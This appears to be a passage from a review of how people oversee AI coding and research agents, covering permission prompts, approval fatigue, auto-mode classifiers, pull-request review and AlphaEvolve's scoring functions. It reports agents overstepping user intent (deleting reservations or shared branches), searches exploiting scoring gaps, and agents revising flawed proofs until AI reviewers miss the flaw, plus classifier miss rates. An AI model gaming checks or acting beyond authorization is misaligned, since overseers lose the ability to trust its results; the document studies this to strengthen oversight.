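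Experts overlook such gaps too. Lahiri describes a Dafny specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to be in both lists and forbade repeats, and expert reviewers rated it strong. But a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy it. An automated check found the gap by changing correct outputs and testing whether the specification rejected the changed versions. Across the evaluation, such checks found three specifications with the wrong rating and two with copying errors, all of which people had missed.

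No study seems to have measured how often people accept wrong specifications and reject right ones. In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 trained students rated 70 pairs of programs and specifications for how well the specifications captured the intended behaviour. The published summary does not compare these ratings with whether the specifications were correct.

An overseer who doesn't read the specification may think "verified" means more than it does. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an existing method that writes programs in Dafny and then translates them into Python. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs for one set of short exercises, but 94.7% of the accepted programs contained no formal statement of what the result should be. The verifier still checked other properties, such as whether the programs would finish. The original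 method was not designed to require more, so the mistake is treating the acceptance rate as a measure of correctness.

In the researchers' own system, every verified program had to refer to a separate specification. Even so, 11.5% of the verified programs on one benchmark and 14.8% on another failed hidden tests. One of their examples of a weak specification requires only that a program meant to find the largest number in a list return a non-negative result.

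### Where these displays break down

A model's tests can repeat the mistake in its code. If a model writes a join that works only when the products table has one row per product, it will probably write sample tables of that kind too, and the faulty join will pass. TiCoder may not help either. If every candidate program copies the lamp order, the lamp test scores 0, which gives TiCoder no basis for showing it. *The Kitchen Loop* (2026) warns that an agent can trivially pass tests it wrote, and recommends checking results against real-world facts that the code's author cannot fake. The shop owner could compare the total value of the joined orders with the payments she received. The copied orders would make the total $3,200 higher than the payments.

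A program can also be wrong even when each step is correct. Suppose a user wants the average order value, and one step calculates it for each region and the next averages the results. If 900 orders in one region average $40 and 100 in another average $140, the program returns $90, although the average across all orders is $50. A user who approves the steps one at a time may not notice that the program averaged regions instead of orders.

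Kazemitabaar's stepwise tool seems particularly vulnerable to this problem. Four participants complained that they couldn't see what was coming next, and one felt less need to validate the result after inspecting each step. The phasewise plan would show both steps together, though users would have more to read. Testing the whole program would also help. Given three $20 orders in one region and one $100 order in the other, the program would return $60 instead of the correct $40.

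In both tools, correcting an early step made the system regenerate every later step and discard the user's edits to those steps. Some participants therefore avoided correcting early steps, even when that was the natural place to make a change. The plans of coding agents raise the same problem on a larger scale.

Users who cannot read code have fewer options. Participants in Kazemitabaar's study relied on reading the code to verify results, whichever tool they used, and one said "you have to know how to code". LEAP's users also needed to know Python to understand the values. Small tests and descriptions like VLP's require much less knowledge of code, though for tests the user must be able to work out the right answer.

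But about 18% of the bugs that Yuan and colleagues studied were not visible in the descriptions, often because they depended on how a library function behaves. The shop's join calls such a function. A description might read "combine orders with products by product number", which is accurate but doesn't mention that the function copies an order when its product appears twice. An owner who doesn't know Python could still see that orders were added from "1,000 orders before this step, 1,040 after it".

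## Plans, checkpoints and permissions for coding agents

The owner of the booking program discovers some rooms have two reservations for the same night. She asks a coding agent to "clean up the double bookings and stop them happening again". She wants a list of the clashes so she can phone the guests, and a fix to the program. The agent misreads her twice. It takes "clean up" to mean deleting the later reservation in each pair. It also counts the day a guest leaves as occupied, so the room cannot take a new guest until the next day.

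She has several chances to catch these mistakes. Before the agent starts, she can set permissions, such as a rule against changing the live reservations. Many agents can also write a plan and wait for her to edit it. While the agent works, she can watch its log, interrupt it, and approve or refuse the actions it asks to take. At the end, it submits a pull request, a proposed change to the shared code that a colleague can review before someone merges it into the program.

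| Where she can act | Agent deletes reservations | Agent blocks the day of departure |
|---|---|---|
| Permission rule | Prevents it if the live database is off limits | No effect, since every step is an ordinary edit |
| Editing the plan | Catches it if the plan mentions deletion | Catches it if the plan defines an overlap |
| Watching and interrupting | Catches it if she sees the command in time | Catches it only if she reads the new code as it appears |
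| Approving an action | Catches it if the request shows what the command does | Catches it if she reads the edit closely |
| Reviewing the pull request | Too late | Catches it if the reviewer notices `<=` where `<` belongs |

The pull request may not show the deletion if the agent wrote a script to do it, ran it and then removed the script. An approval request that displays only `python fix_overlaps.py` is little better, since the owner would have to open that file to learn what it does. A plan could expose both mistakes before they had any effect, but it would have to be specific, because the owner couldn't spot the first mistake in "resolve existing overlaps" or the second in "reject overlapping dates".

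### Autonomy levels and permission rules

An autonomy level sets how much an agent may do without approval. Claude Code originally requested approval by default for every file write and shell command (an instruction to the computer's operating system), according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Users can add rules that allow certain commands, or turn off the requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced auto mode as the default for Pro, Max and Team plans from August. In this mode, a separate model called a classifier checks the agent's riskier actions and blocks those it classifies as destructive or unauthorized.

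These are all parameter controls, so the owner can't use them to explain what she meant by "clean up". A rule protecting the live database would still have saved her reservations, but no such rule would have prevented the departure-day mistake, which the agent made in files it had to edit.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. They recruited participants in August and September 2026 through social media, referrals and a paid survey platform, and discarded about two thirds of the 583 submissions as incomplete or unreliable. The developers rated how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, from 1 (close supervision) to 5 (independent work). Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in the ratings, while differences between activities explained only 2.1%. Developers seem to choose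 a level of autonomy more by personal habit than by the stakes of the activity, though most of the variation remained unexplained. Those who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review.

A classifier can misread a request too. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code). The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the local copies. Anthropic designed the classifier to block such actions. In Anthropic's tests, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from ordinary use, but let through 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorized. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had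 flagged the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented.

### Plans as goal views

An editable plan shows how the agent has understood the task while a misunderstanding is still easy to correct. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers about how they oversee agents. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and 12 of the developers worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own company.

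Many of the developers put considerable effort into planning. They questioned the agent's design choices, and some wrote the crucial piece of code themselves to show what they wanted. They also split work into small tasks, which left the agent fewer decisions to get wrong and made the results easier to test. One had learned to do this after an agent made an important technical decision, forgot it hours later and made a different one. Developers found it hard to judge how much detail to give, because they did not always know in advance which of their assumptions the agent would miss.

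A plan is also only a model's description of what the agent will do, and the agent may not follow it. Several of the developers still treated the plan as an accurate account of the work when they reviewed the result. "I don't care what it does in between," one said. For the booking program, relying on the plan in this way would be a mistake if the owner had corrected it to "list the clashes" and the agent had deleted them anyway.

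Users seem to read plans rather than approve them by reflex. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans presented for approval, but only 3% of individual permission requests. These rates don't measure how well users catch errors, because nobody knows how many of the plans or requests were wrong. Agents probably propose flawed plans much more often than dangerous commands, and a user may reject a sound plan because reading it gave her a better idea.

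We don't know whether they reject the right ones. In Kazemitabaar's experiment on data analysis, people felt more in control when they could edit the steps and plans, but there was no clear evidence that they missed fewer errors.

### Watching and interrupting

In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% of developers said that they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. They gave these reasons for intervening:

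| Reason | Share of developers |
|---|---|
| The agent misunderstood the task or took a wrong direction | 65% |
| It chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach | 54% |
| It changed more than requested | 51% |
| It was about to modify files it should not touch | 35% |
| It was about to run a risky or destructive command | 34% |

The two most common reasons concern what the developer meant, which permission rules cannot express. Rules can address the last two directly. This is a point in favour of goal views, though rules may already have prevented some of the problems they can address. Of the same developers, 63% required approval or warnings before risky actions, and 53% restricted what the agent could access. The table counts developers, so it does not show how often each problem occurred or how often developers missed it.

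The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely watched their agents. Most never looked at the agent's reasoning while it worked, and those who did skimmed it. Some instead relied on signs such as an unusually long run. The developers mostly delegated small tasks that finished quickly, which left little to watch. The interviews also took place a year before the survey, and a developer who glances at the screen now and then could honestly tick "watched and intervened when needed". Interrupting an agent did not always help. One developer had to stop the agent, rewrite the request and start again because redirecting it didn't get it back on track.

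Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on usage records, which don't depend on what users remember or how a question is worded. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions (a turn is the agent's work from when it starts until it next stops).

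Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users replace step-by-step approval with active monitoring. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives the change less weight, noting that these users "don't intervene much more often". The difference may not come from experience, since people who go on to complete 750 sessions may have worked this way from the start. Also, not every interruption corrects a mistake. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions that Claude itself classified, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

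Agents can also stop on their own to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may not be stopping at the right moments. An agent has no reason to ask what the owner meant by "clean up" if it considers only one meaning.

### Why people stop reading approval requests

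Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic, which put the figure at 93% in an earlier post. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness. If one in 1,000 requests were dangerous, a perfectly careful user would approve 99.9%.

But it is hard to keep reading carefully when danger is this rare. Suppose an agent makes 200 requests a day, and each takes 15 seconds to read properly. The user would spend 50 minutes a day reading and encounter one dangerous command every five days, after more than four hours of reading. Approving a harmless request unread saves her time and has no bad consequences, so she can easily form the habit before a dangerous one appears. Anthropic calls the result approval fatigue. Wu and colleagues cite earlier research in which people paid less attention to warnings the more often they saw them.

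Anthropic tested how often people refuse a dangerous permission request. The 1,053 paid testers worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

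A hit rate of 13.6% is very low, but it may not generalize to ordinary work, for several reasons. The testers had less reason to read requests carefully than people whose own data is at risk. Anthropic published the result in support of a change to its own product, and it reports no false-alarm rate for either the testers or the classifier in this experiment. The decline during sessions fits approval fatigue, but unless the researchers randomized when the dangerous command appeared, testers who got through 50 requests may have been approving them quickly from the start.

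Many users have chosen to see fewer permission requests. Anthropic reports that 62% have bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks off. Some rules allow any command that runs Python, which is almost the same as allowing everything. With such a rule in ordinary permission mode, `python fix_overlaps.py` would delete the reservations without a permission request.

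Developers who review AI-written code carefully do not seem to be more careful about approving agents' actions. Among developers who told Wu and colleagues that they carefully reviewed most or all AI-written code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way than those who reported none (70% compared with 43%). This difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more requests.

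Developers who inspected diffs were an exception. They less often skipped close review when approving destructive commands, access to secrets and two other sensitive types of action. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. All of these answers describe habits, and approving a familiar command without reading it can be reasonable.

### Check-ins at milestones

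One response to approval fatigue is to have the agent check in less often and at better-chosen moments. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) surveyed 21 software engineers who use coding agents. Eleven preferred check-ins at key milestones, and two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened. Among Wu's respondents, 65% wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to do so when instructions were ambiguous.

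Hedwig is a coding agent that learns from the developer's earlier decisions when to check in with them. The developer can also state rules in ordinary language. A strict rule, such as never writing to a certain folder, becomes a hard constraint that Hedwig enforces regardless of what its language model proposes. Hedwig stores softer preferences and past corrections as short notes and adds the relevant ones to the model's instructions for later tasks.

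A small statistical model scores the remaining actions. It uses 13 features, including the size of the change, how much of the program it could affect, whether it is relevant to security, and how often the developer has approved or denied similar actions. The model is a logistic regression, which multiplies each feature x by a weight w, adds the results to a constant b, and converts the total t into a score between 0 and 1:

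t = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₃x₁₃

score = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

In the researchers' demonstration, Hedwig silently approved actions that scored above 0.90, approved those between 0.20 and 0.90 but listed them for later inspection, and stopped to ask about those below 0.20. Suppose a change to the booking program has t = −1.7, which gives a score of 0.15, so Hedwig asks the owner. If the owner approves several similar changes and t rises to −1.2, the next one scores 0.23 and goes ahead without a question. Hedwig also adjusts the weights after each decision. Some check-ins, such as the one for a plan that affects several files, can occur whatever the score.

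Learning from approvals is risky if people approve without reading, because the system may treat fatigue as trust and ask for approval even less often. Hedwig is meant to record how carefully the developer reviews each change, but Shukla and colleagues have not tested it with real users.

The evaluation of Hedwig used two small programming tasks with 11 file changes in total, with one run per condition. The researchers gave Hedwig invented histories of a cautious and a permissive developer, and gave Claude Code written instructions stating the same preferences. Another language model decided which changes required a check-in.

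| | Check-ins required | Hedwig | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious developer | 4 | All 4, plus 2 unnecessary | 2 of 4, none unnecessary |
| Permissive developer | 0 | 4 unnecessary | None |

Hedwig was better at stopping where the cautious developer would want it to, but it interrupted the permissive developer unnecessarily. With so few changes, either result could change in a second run. The test also ends where the developer would start reading, so it doesn't measure the reading itself. The 1,053 testers all had a chance to refuse a dangerous command, and most approved it.

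Most of the evidence for milestone check-ins likewise concerns what people want. Shukla and colleagues cite a study of 48 people in which 81% preferred intermediate checkpoints to a single confirmation at the end. When Wu and colleagues asked what would make developers give agents more autonomy, 66% of the 175 usable answers mentioned reliability, 35% mentioned seeing what the agent does and why, 34% mentioned limits on the agent, and 19% mentioned ways to undo or contain mistakes. None of the surveys measured whether meeting these preferences helps people catch errors. Wu and colleagues hypothesize, but have not tested, that previewing an action's effects would improve decisions and not just confidence.

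### Reviewing twice as many changes

Pull request review is the last chance to catch the departure-day mistake, and agents have increased the number of reviews needed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technical head set a goal in June 2025 of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

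The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Silent approvals, in which the reviewer accepts the change without a comment, stayed at about 50%.

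People did more reviewing than before in absolute numbers. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were 310 at the end. The number with a human comment rose by about two thirds, from about 39 to about 65, while the number with no human review rose ninefold, from about 11 to about 99.

Other evidence on how people review AI-written code is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organizations, many of them AI developers. About 80% of pull requests without detected AI use received a formal human review, and the rate for AI pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted results by contributor, so it may come from a small number of very active people. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests made by people working with AI closed without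 an explicit review.

At the company that He and colleagues studied, thinner review did not lead to more reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones. The merge rate also stayed roughly flat, falling from 91% to 85%, but reviewers decide what to merge, so it is a poor measure of quality when they have less time for each change. Reverts are more informative because they happen after merging, and the revert rate should have risen if many more AI-written changes had quickly and visibly broken the product. He and colleagues reasonably take the flat revert rate as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

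It is much weaker evidence that the reviews still work. Developers can revert only the errors they notice, and they may notice fewer when fewer of them have read the code. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 changes contain a serious error:

| | Thorough review | Thin review |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught before merging | 30 | 10 |
| Errors merged | 20 | 40 |
| Errors noticed later and reverted | 10 | 10 |
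| Errors still in the program | 10 | 30 |

Both teams revert 10 changes, although the second has three times as many errors left. A flat revert rate would also fit more reassuring explanations. The AI reviewers may catch what people used to catch, or the agents may make fewer serious mistakes than the developers did. The human reviews may also never have caught many errors of the kind that lead to reverts.

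Developers can also fix an error with a new change instead of reverting the original. In April 2026, the number of bug-fix pull requests per developer was an estimated 2.6 times what it would have been without AI, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. He and colleagues could not tell whether the extra fixes addressed old defects or new ones in AI-written code. In the two weeks after an AI-authored change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository. This is mildly reassuring, but the data did not show whether the fix and the original change involved the same files.

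The booking program's departure-day mistake could escape all of these measures. The program would turn away some guests who could have stayed, but it would not crash, and the owner might blame the empty rooms on a slow season. To estimate how many such errors pass review, a company could have a second group of developers carefully re-examine a random sample of merged changes, including changes that reviewers had approved without comment.

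## Steering a long search through its scoring function

The owner of the booking program could approve an agent's plan because it had only a few steps. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for mathematical constructions, can write tens of thousands of programs over several days, too many for anyone to approve one at a time. Its users instead write a rule for scoring the programs, and the system looks for a program that scores well.

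### How AlphaEvolve works

In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the user supplies a problem statement in ordinary language, an initial program and an evaluation function. Suppose she wants to place 11 points inside a triangle of area 1 so that no three form a very small triangle. The initial program might choose the points at random. The evaluation function calculates the areas of all 165 triangles the points form and returns the smallest area as the score.

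A language model then rewrites some of the better programs, the evaluation function scores the new versions, and the next round starts from the best of them. AlphaEvolve cannot change the evaluation function. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) mostly used programs that themselves search for a construction. Each program has a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best construction so far. For 11 points in an equilateral triangle, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement in which the smallest triangle formed by three of the points has an area of at least 0.0365, which beat the previous record.

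Steering through a scoring function falls between a parameter control and a goal view. The user sets the function before the run and then waits, as with a time limit. Because the function is a program, it can describe what she is looking for, which a slider can't. But she has no plan to approve and can't choose which program the system tries next.

She can also put advice in the problem statement. Georgiev and colleagues wanted to place as many points as possible on a 64 × 64 grid with no three forming an isosceles triangle. Earlier researchers had found 110 points and spent months looking for 112. Georgiev's team advised AlphaEvolve that the best arrangements are probably almost symmetrical, with most points near the edge, and it found 112 in a few days.

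However, advice does not override the score. In a tiling problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the same researchers asked AlphaEvolve for a method that works on an n × n grid for every n, but scored its programs only on values of n that are perfect squares, such as 36. AlphaEvolve found optimal tilings for perfect squares, but its method gave inconsistent results for other values of n.

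A long search also makes small gaps in the scoring rule much more dangerous. Suppose one new program in 5,000 happens to exploit a gap. If the system writes 20,000 programs, there is about a 98% chance that at least one will. That program gets a high score, and the language model builds on it.

### A score better than the best possible answer

One of Georgiev and colleagues' own scoring rules had such a gap. The problem was to find how few triangles a very large graph can have if it contains a given share of the possible edges. A graph is a set of points with edges joining some of the pairs, and a triangle is three points with an edge between each pair.

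If the points fall into two equal groups and edges join every pair from different groups, the graph has half of the possible edges and no triangles. With three equal groups, it has two thirds of the possible edges, and 2/9 of all sets of three points form triangles. Between these two cases, the minimum share of triangles for a given share of edges follows a known curve. The curve bulges upwards, so a straight line between its ends runs below it, through combinations of edges and triangles that no graph can have.

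The researchers asked AlphaEvolve for 100 graphs without telling it what the problem was. The evaluation function plotted each graph's share of edges against its share of triangles, joined the plotted points with straight lines and measured the area underneath. AlphaEvolve had to minimize this area.

For the stretch between one half and two thirds of the edges, the areas work out as follows, with a smaller area counting as better:

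| Graphs submitted | Original rule | Corrected rule |
|---|---|---|
| Only the two at the ends | 0.0185 | 0.0288 |
| The two at the ends and the best one halfway | 0.0192 | 0.0243 |
| Area under the true curve | 0.0194 | 0.0194 |

Under the original rule, adding a correct graph in the middle made the score worse. AlphaEvolve spaced the points in its solutions so that the lines cut off as much of the bulge as possible, which made the total area smaller than that under the true curve.

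The corrected rule uses the fact that the minimum never falls as the share of edges grows, and that its slope never exceeds 3. From each plotted point, the evaluation function draws a horizontal line to the left and a line with slope 3 to the right, then measures the area below all of these lines. This area can't be smaller than the area under the true curve, and adding the graph in the middle now improves the score. With this rule, AlphaEvolve's solutions converged to the known curve.

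The error was in the lines connecting the graphs' points on the plot. Checking the graphs one by one would not have exposed it, because each was a real graph with the edges and triangles that the plot showed. Georgiev and colleagues noticed the error because they knew the best possible score. On an open problem, where that score is unknown, they might have mistaken an impossible score for a discovery.

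Other exploits interfere with the measurement more directly. One mathematician told Bäuerle and colleagues that AlphaEvolve had created a new type of list and redefined its length. If a score depends on the number of items in a list, such a program can raise the score without adding any items.

### Google DeepMind's interface

AlphaEvolve originally ran from a command line, and users had to write scripts and read text logs. Bäuerle and colleagues built a web interface that helps users write the scoring rule and judge what the search finds.

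The user describes the problem to a configuration assistant, which drafts the problem statement, the initial program and the evaluation function. She can edit these directly or ask for changes in a chat. The assistant's instructions include what the developers have learned about making searches succeed, for example that a program that searches for points within a time limit often does better than one that lists them directly. The assistant also writes code to draw the constructions, so that she can judge them without reading the programs.

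Before launching the search, the user runs the initial program and the evaluation function in a trial. She quickly sees the score and the drawing, whereas a full run may take days and thousands of calls to a language model. Another language model acts as a critic and looks for the kinds of scoring exploits that the developers have seen before.

During the run, a dashboard shows how many programs AlphaEvolve has generated and how many have failed. A chart shows the best score over time, and a tree shows which candidate came from which. The user can select a candidate to see its construction, a drawing and a short AI-written summary of its method.

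A user can't tell a discovery from an exploit by the score history alone, since both raise the score. A drawing may help. If the score is 112 points but the drawing shows 60, the user has a reason to check how the program counts them. In the graph problem, she would have had to plot the lines against the known curve.

### Eleven mathematicians and 2,300 experiments

Bäuerle and colleagues gave 11 mathematicians access to the interface for three months. Some rarely wrote code, while others were proficient in Python. Each had a 45-minute introduction and then worked on problems of their own choice. The researchers interviewed them after three to four weeks and analysed the interviews, messages and usage records. The participants ran more than 2,300 experiments, or about 200 each.

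Most participants started with a short description and expected to correct it. One spent little time on the first version because it seemed easier to see what the assistant guessed and then fix that. Participants relied heavily on the trial run at this stage. One representative participant ran several short experiments, with changes to the setup in between, before the runs that lasted for days.

Some mistakes appeared only during these longer runs. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (Bérczi, 2026) gives a first-hand account of work that Bäuerle and colleagues cite as an outcome of their study. Bérczi was studying a procedure that repeatedly modifies a geometric shape to remove its singularities, the points where it is not smooth. He wanted a function whose value falls as the procedure advances, though not necessarily at every step, because such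 a function could help prove that the procedure always ends.

In the first few runs, some candidates used information about how far the procedure had gone, such as a count of the objects it had created. Such a function can keep falling just by counting down, whatever happens to the singularity. Bérczi removed this history from the candidates' inputs and added a test to check that identical inputs always give identical outputs.

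He could also tell from the drawings and logs that some perfect scores came from weak test cases or faults in the scoring. Later, a function passed on all 71 of his test singularities, but he then found a counterexample to a conjecture based on it and enlarged the test set to 100. He ran about eleven experiments, each taking three hours to two days, and spent more time revising the scoring and the tests than on anything else.

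A scoring rule can also be correct but give the search too little guidance. One participant was looking for the smallest number of hyperplanes (flat surfaces in higher dimensions) that together slice every edge of a shape. Counting only complete solutions didn't show whether AlphaEvolve was getting closer, so the participant asked about partial scores. But partial scores can rank an incomplete solution above a complete one. Suppose the score is the number of hyperplanes plus 0.1 for each percent of edges missed, and lower is better. Five hyperplanes that miss 1% of the edges would score 5.1 and beat a complete solution with six. With a penalty of 2 per percent, they would score 7, which is worse than the complete solution but still better than five that miss 10%.

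A member of the AlphaEvolve team suggested a high penalty in a discussion channel open to all participants. The study therefore can't separate the benefit of the interface from the benefit of access to the people who built the system.

On the first day of an experiment, participants checked several times that it was still running, then looked at it about once a day or less. They used the score chart to judge whether progress was real or could be explained by chance and rounding error. Apart from the chart, they most often looked at the constructions and the drawings of them. The AI-written summaries were vague but helped participants decide which programs to examine more closely. Participants seldom tried to follow the code, which could be more than 1,000 lines long. They sometimes let a search continue after a good result to see whether a simpler solution would appear.

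Ignoring most of the code was reasonable, since an untidy program can still find a correct construction, but a mistake in the evaluation function affects every candidate. Some participants found that when they asked the assistant to change one function, it sometimes ruined the rest of the evaluation code. They also had trouble telling their many similar experiments apart, so they could easily lose track of which rule had produced which result.

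Bäuerle and colleagues say the critic caught common exploits before launch, but exploits still often appeared during the runs. They don't report how many exploits the critic caught or missed, or how often it objected to a sound rule.

The system's developers wrote the study, which was qualitative and had no comparison interface. It shows how experts worked with the tool and led to several published papers, but it doesn't show that the drawings or the tree helped them reject more false results than a score alone would have. Participants also had no strict computing limits. Someone who pays for each run might test the rule more carefully before launch, or be slower to abandon a run that has gone wrong.

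### Google's AI co-mathematician

Another Google system lets the user change the goals as well as the measure of success. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a workspace where a mathematician talks to a coordinator, a language model that assigns work to other AI agents. In the paper's example, the user wants to know the largest possible size of a sofa that must turn both left and right around corners in a corridor. The coordinator asks whether she wants to prove that the best known sofa is optimal or just establish any upper limit. It then proposes a research question and a list of goals, such as reviewing the literature, writing a search program and running it. The user asks for changes to the wording, and work begins only after she approves the goals.

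Each goal gets one or more workstreams, which write reports she can read while the work continues. She can message the coordinator at any time to suggest a method or ask for a new workstream. If the search becomes too slow, the coordinator may ask her for an idea. The goals resemble entries in a blueprint, but all of the system's proofs are informal, so no proof assistant checks the results.

The workspace also keeps failed attempts. Marc Lackenby, one of the first users, asked about an open problem in group theory, and the system started one workstream to prove the claim and another to disprove it. The first result was a proof that an AI reviewer had marked as flawed. Lackenby saw that its strategy was clever and knew how to fill the gap, which led to a complete proof. A scoring rule that gave one point for a correct proof and none for a flawed one would have scored this attempt the same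 as a useless one.

Intermediate results can also show that the question needs correcting. Bérczi, who also used this system, asked about a conjecture on the coefficients in an expansion. A workstream calculated examples and found that the conjecture was false for n = 1 and n = 2 but seemed to hold for larger n, so it changed the claim before looking for a proof. This was useful, but a user who read only "proved" could miss that the claim had changed. Mathematicians were still reviewing the proof when Zheng and colleagues published.

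Lackenby thought the co-mathematician worked best when the user was familiar with the area, and Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve always did much better with an expert on the problem than with a non-expert.

The evidence for the workspace is even more limited than for AlphaEvolve's interface. Zheng and colleagues, who built it, describe three successful cases and say, without giving numbers, that other users found it less effective. The system also solved 48% of the problems in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, but this is not evidence that editable goals help, because for that test the researchers removed the opening conversation and set a single goal, "solve the problem".

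Editable goals don't prevent exploits either. A workstream can finish only when every AI reviewer has approved its report, so approval works much like a score. Zheng and colleagues found that agents sometimes revised a flawed argument until the reviewers could no longer detect the flaw, although this was relatively rare. In other cases, agents and reviewers disagreed endlessly, and the reasoning got worse with each round. Users learned to recognize these loops and to trust the results less.

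A finished report may also look more reliable than it is, because mathematicians tend to associate neat typesetting with careful reasoning. To counter this impression, the developers label the reports as working documents and add margin notes, but they have not measured whether this helps readers judge the arguments more accurately.

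## Pointing the overseer to what needs checking

When an overseer can't read all the work, a tool can pick out the parts most likely to be wrong. Suppose a coding agent makes 200 decisions while rebuilding the booking program, 4 of them wrong, and the owner has time to check 10. If she chooses at random, she will find 0.2 errors on average, and she has an 81% chance of finding none.

To find three of the four, she needs a list of ten decisions of which 30% are wrong, although only 2% of all the decisions are. A tool that merely flags suspicious decisions can easily fall short of this. Here she checks ten of the flagged decisions at random and recognizes every error she checks:

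| Wrong decisions flagged | Correct decisions flagged | Total flags | Errors found in ten checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 10% | 22.6 | 1.3 |
| 100% | 10% | 23.6 | 1.7 |
| 75% | 3.5% | 9.9 | 3.0 |

When errors are this rare, reducing false alarms can help her more than catching every error.

### Marking code the model is unsure of

An editor can, with little computation, highlight the tokens to which the language model gave the lowest probabilities. But a token may have a low probability only because other tokens would work just as well. If a variable could be called `total`, `sum` or `result`, each name may get a low probability although none is a mistake. The model can also give a high probability to a wrong token.

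In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared these highlights with ones that predict what programmers will change. They had six people repair each of three programs written by OpenAI's Codex model, then highlighted the tokens that at least four of the six had edited. Thirty other programmers each repaired the same three programs, two with a different type of highlight and the third with none, and had ten minutes for each program.

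One program was meant to write numbers in base 7 but added an extra "0" to every result. The predicted-edit version highlighted only that "0", while the low-probability version highlighted correct words such as `if` and `return`.

| | No highlights | Low probability | Predicted edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Average time | 9.28 min | 9.58 min | 8.61 min |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |

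Programmers were significantly faster with highlights on predicted edits than with highlights on low-probability code (p = 0.003), but accuracy did not differ significantly (p = 0.145). Highlighting low-probability code brought no clear benefit over having no highlights. One participant called the low-probability highlights "noise" and ignored them.

The predicted edits show how useful good highlights could be, but an ordinary code editor can't produce them this way, because it won't have six earlier repairs of the user's new program to learn from. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest learning from large records of programmers' edits instead. Their experiment also couldn't measure false alarms on correct programs, because all three programs contained errors.

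One worry about highlights is that people will neglect everything else, but highlighting predicted edits probably did not make programmers edit the unmarked code less. With these highlights, they left 87.1% of the unmarked tokens unchanged. Without highlights, they kept 79.3% of all tokens, a lower figure because it includes the tokens most in need of repair. They kept 53.5% of the tokens that the predicted-edit version would have marked, which implies that they kept about 87% of the rest.

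The base-7 task showed a weak sign of overreliance. Deleting the extra "0" passed the tests but left one special case wrong. Three of nine people with predicted edits made this mistake, compared with two of eleven without highlights, and those three finished sooner. These numbers are too small to show an effect.

### Written criticism

Some participants complained that a highlight did not show them what to change. A critic, a model that comments on the faults in a piece of work, can show them.

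OpenAI's CriticGPT is an early example for code. In one case, a program was supposed to open only files inside the folder `/safedir`, but it only checked whether the file's path started with that name, so files in `/safedir_private` would also pass. CriticGPT quoted the line, explained that similarly named folders could get around the check, and suggested a safer method.

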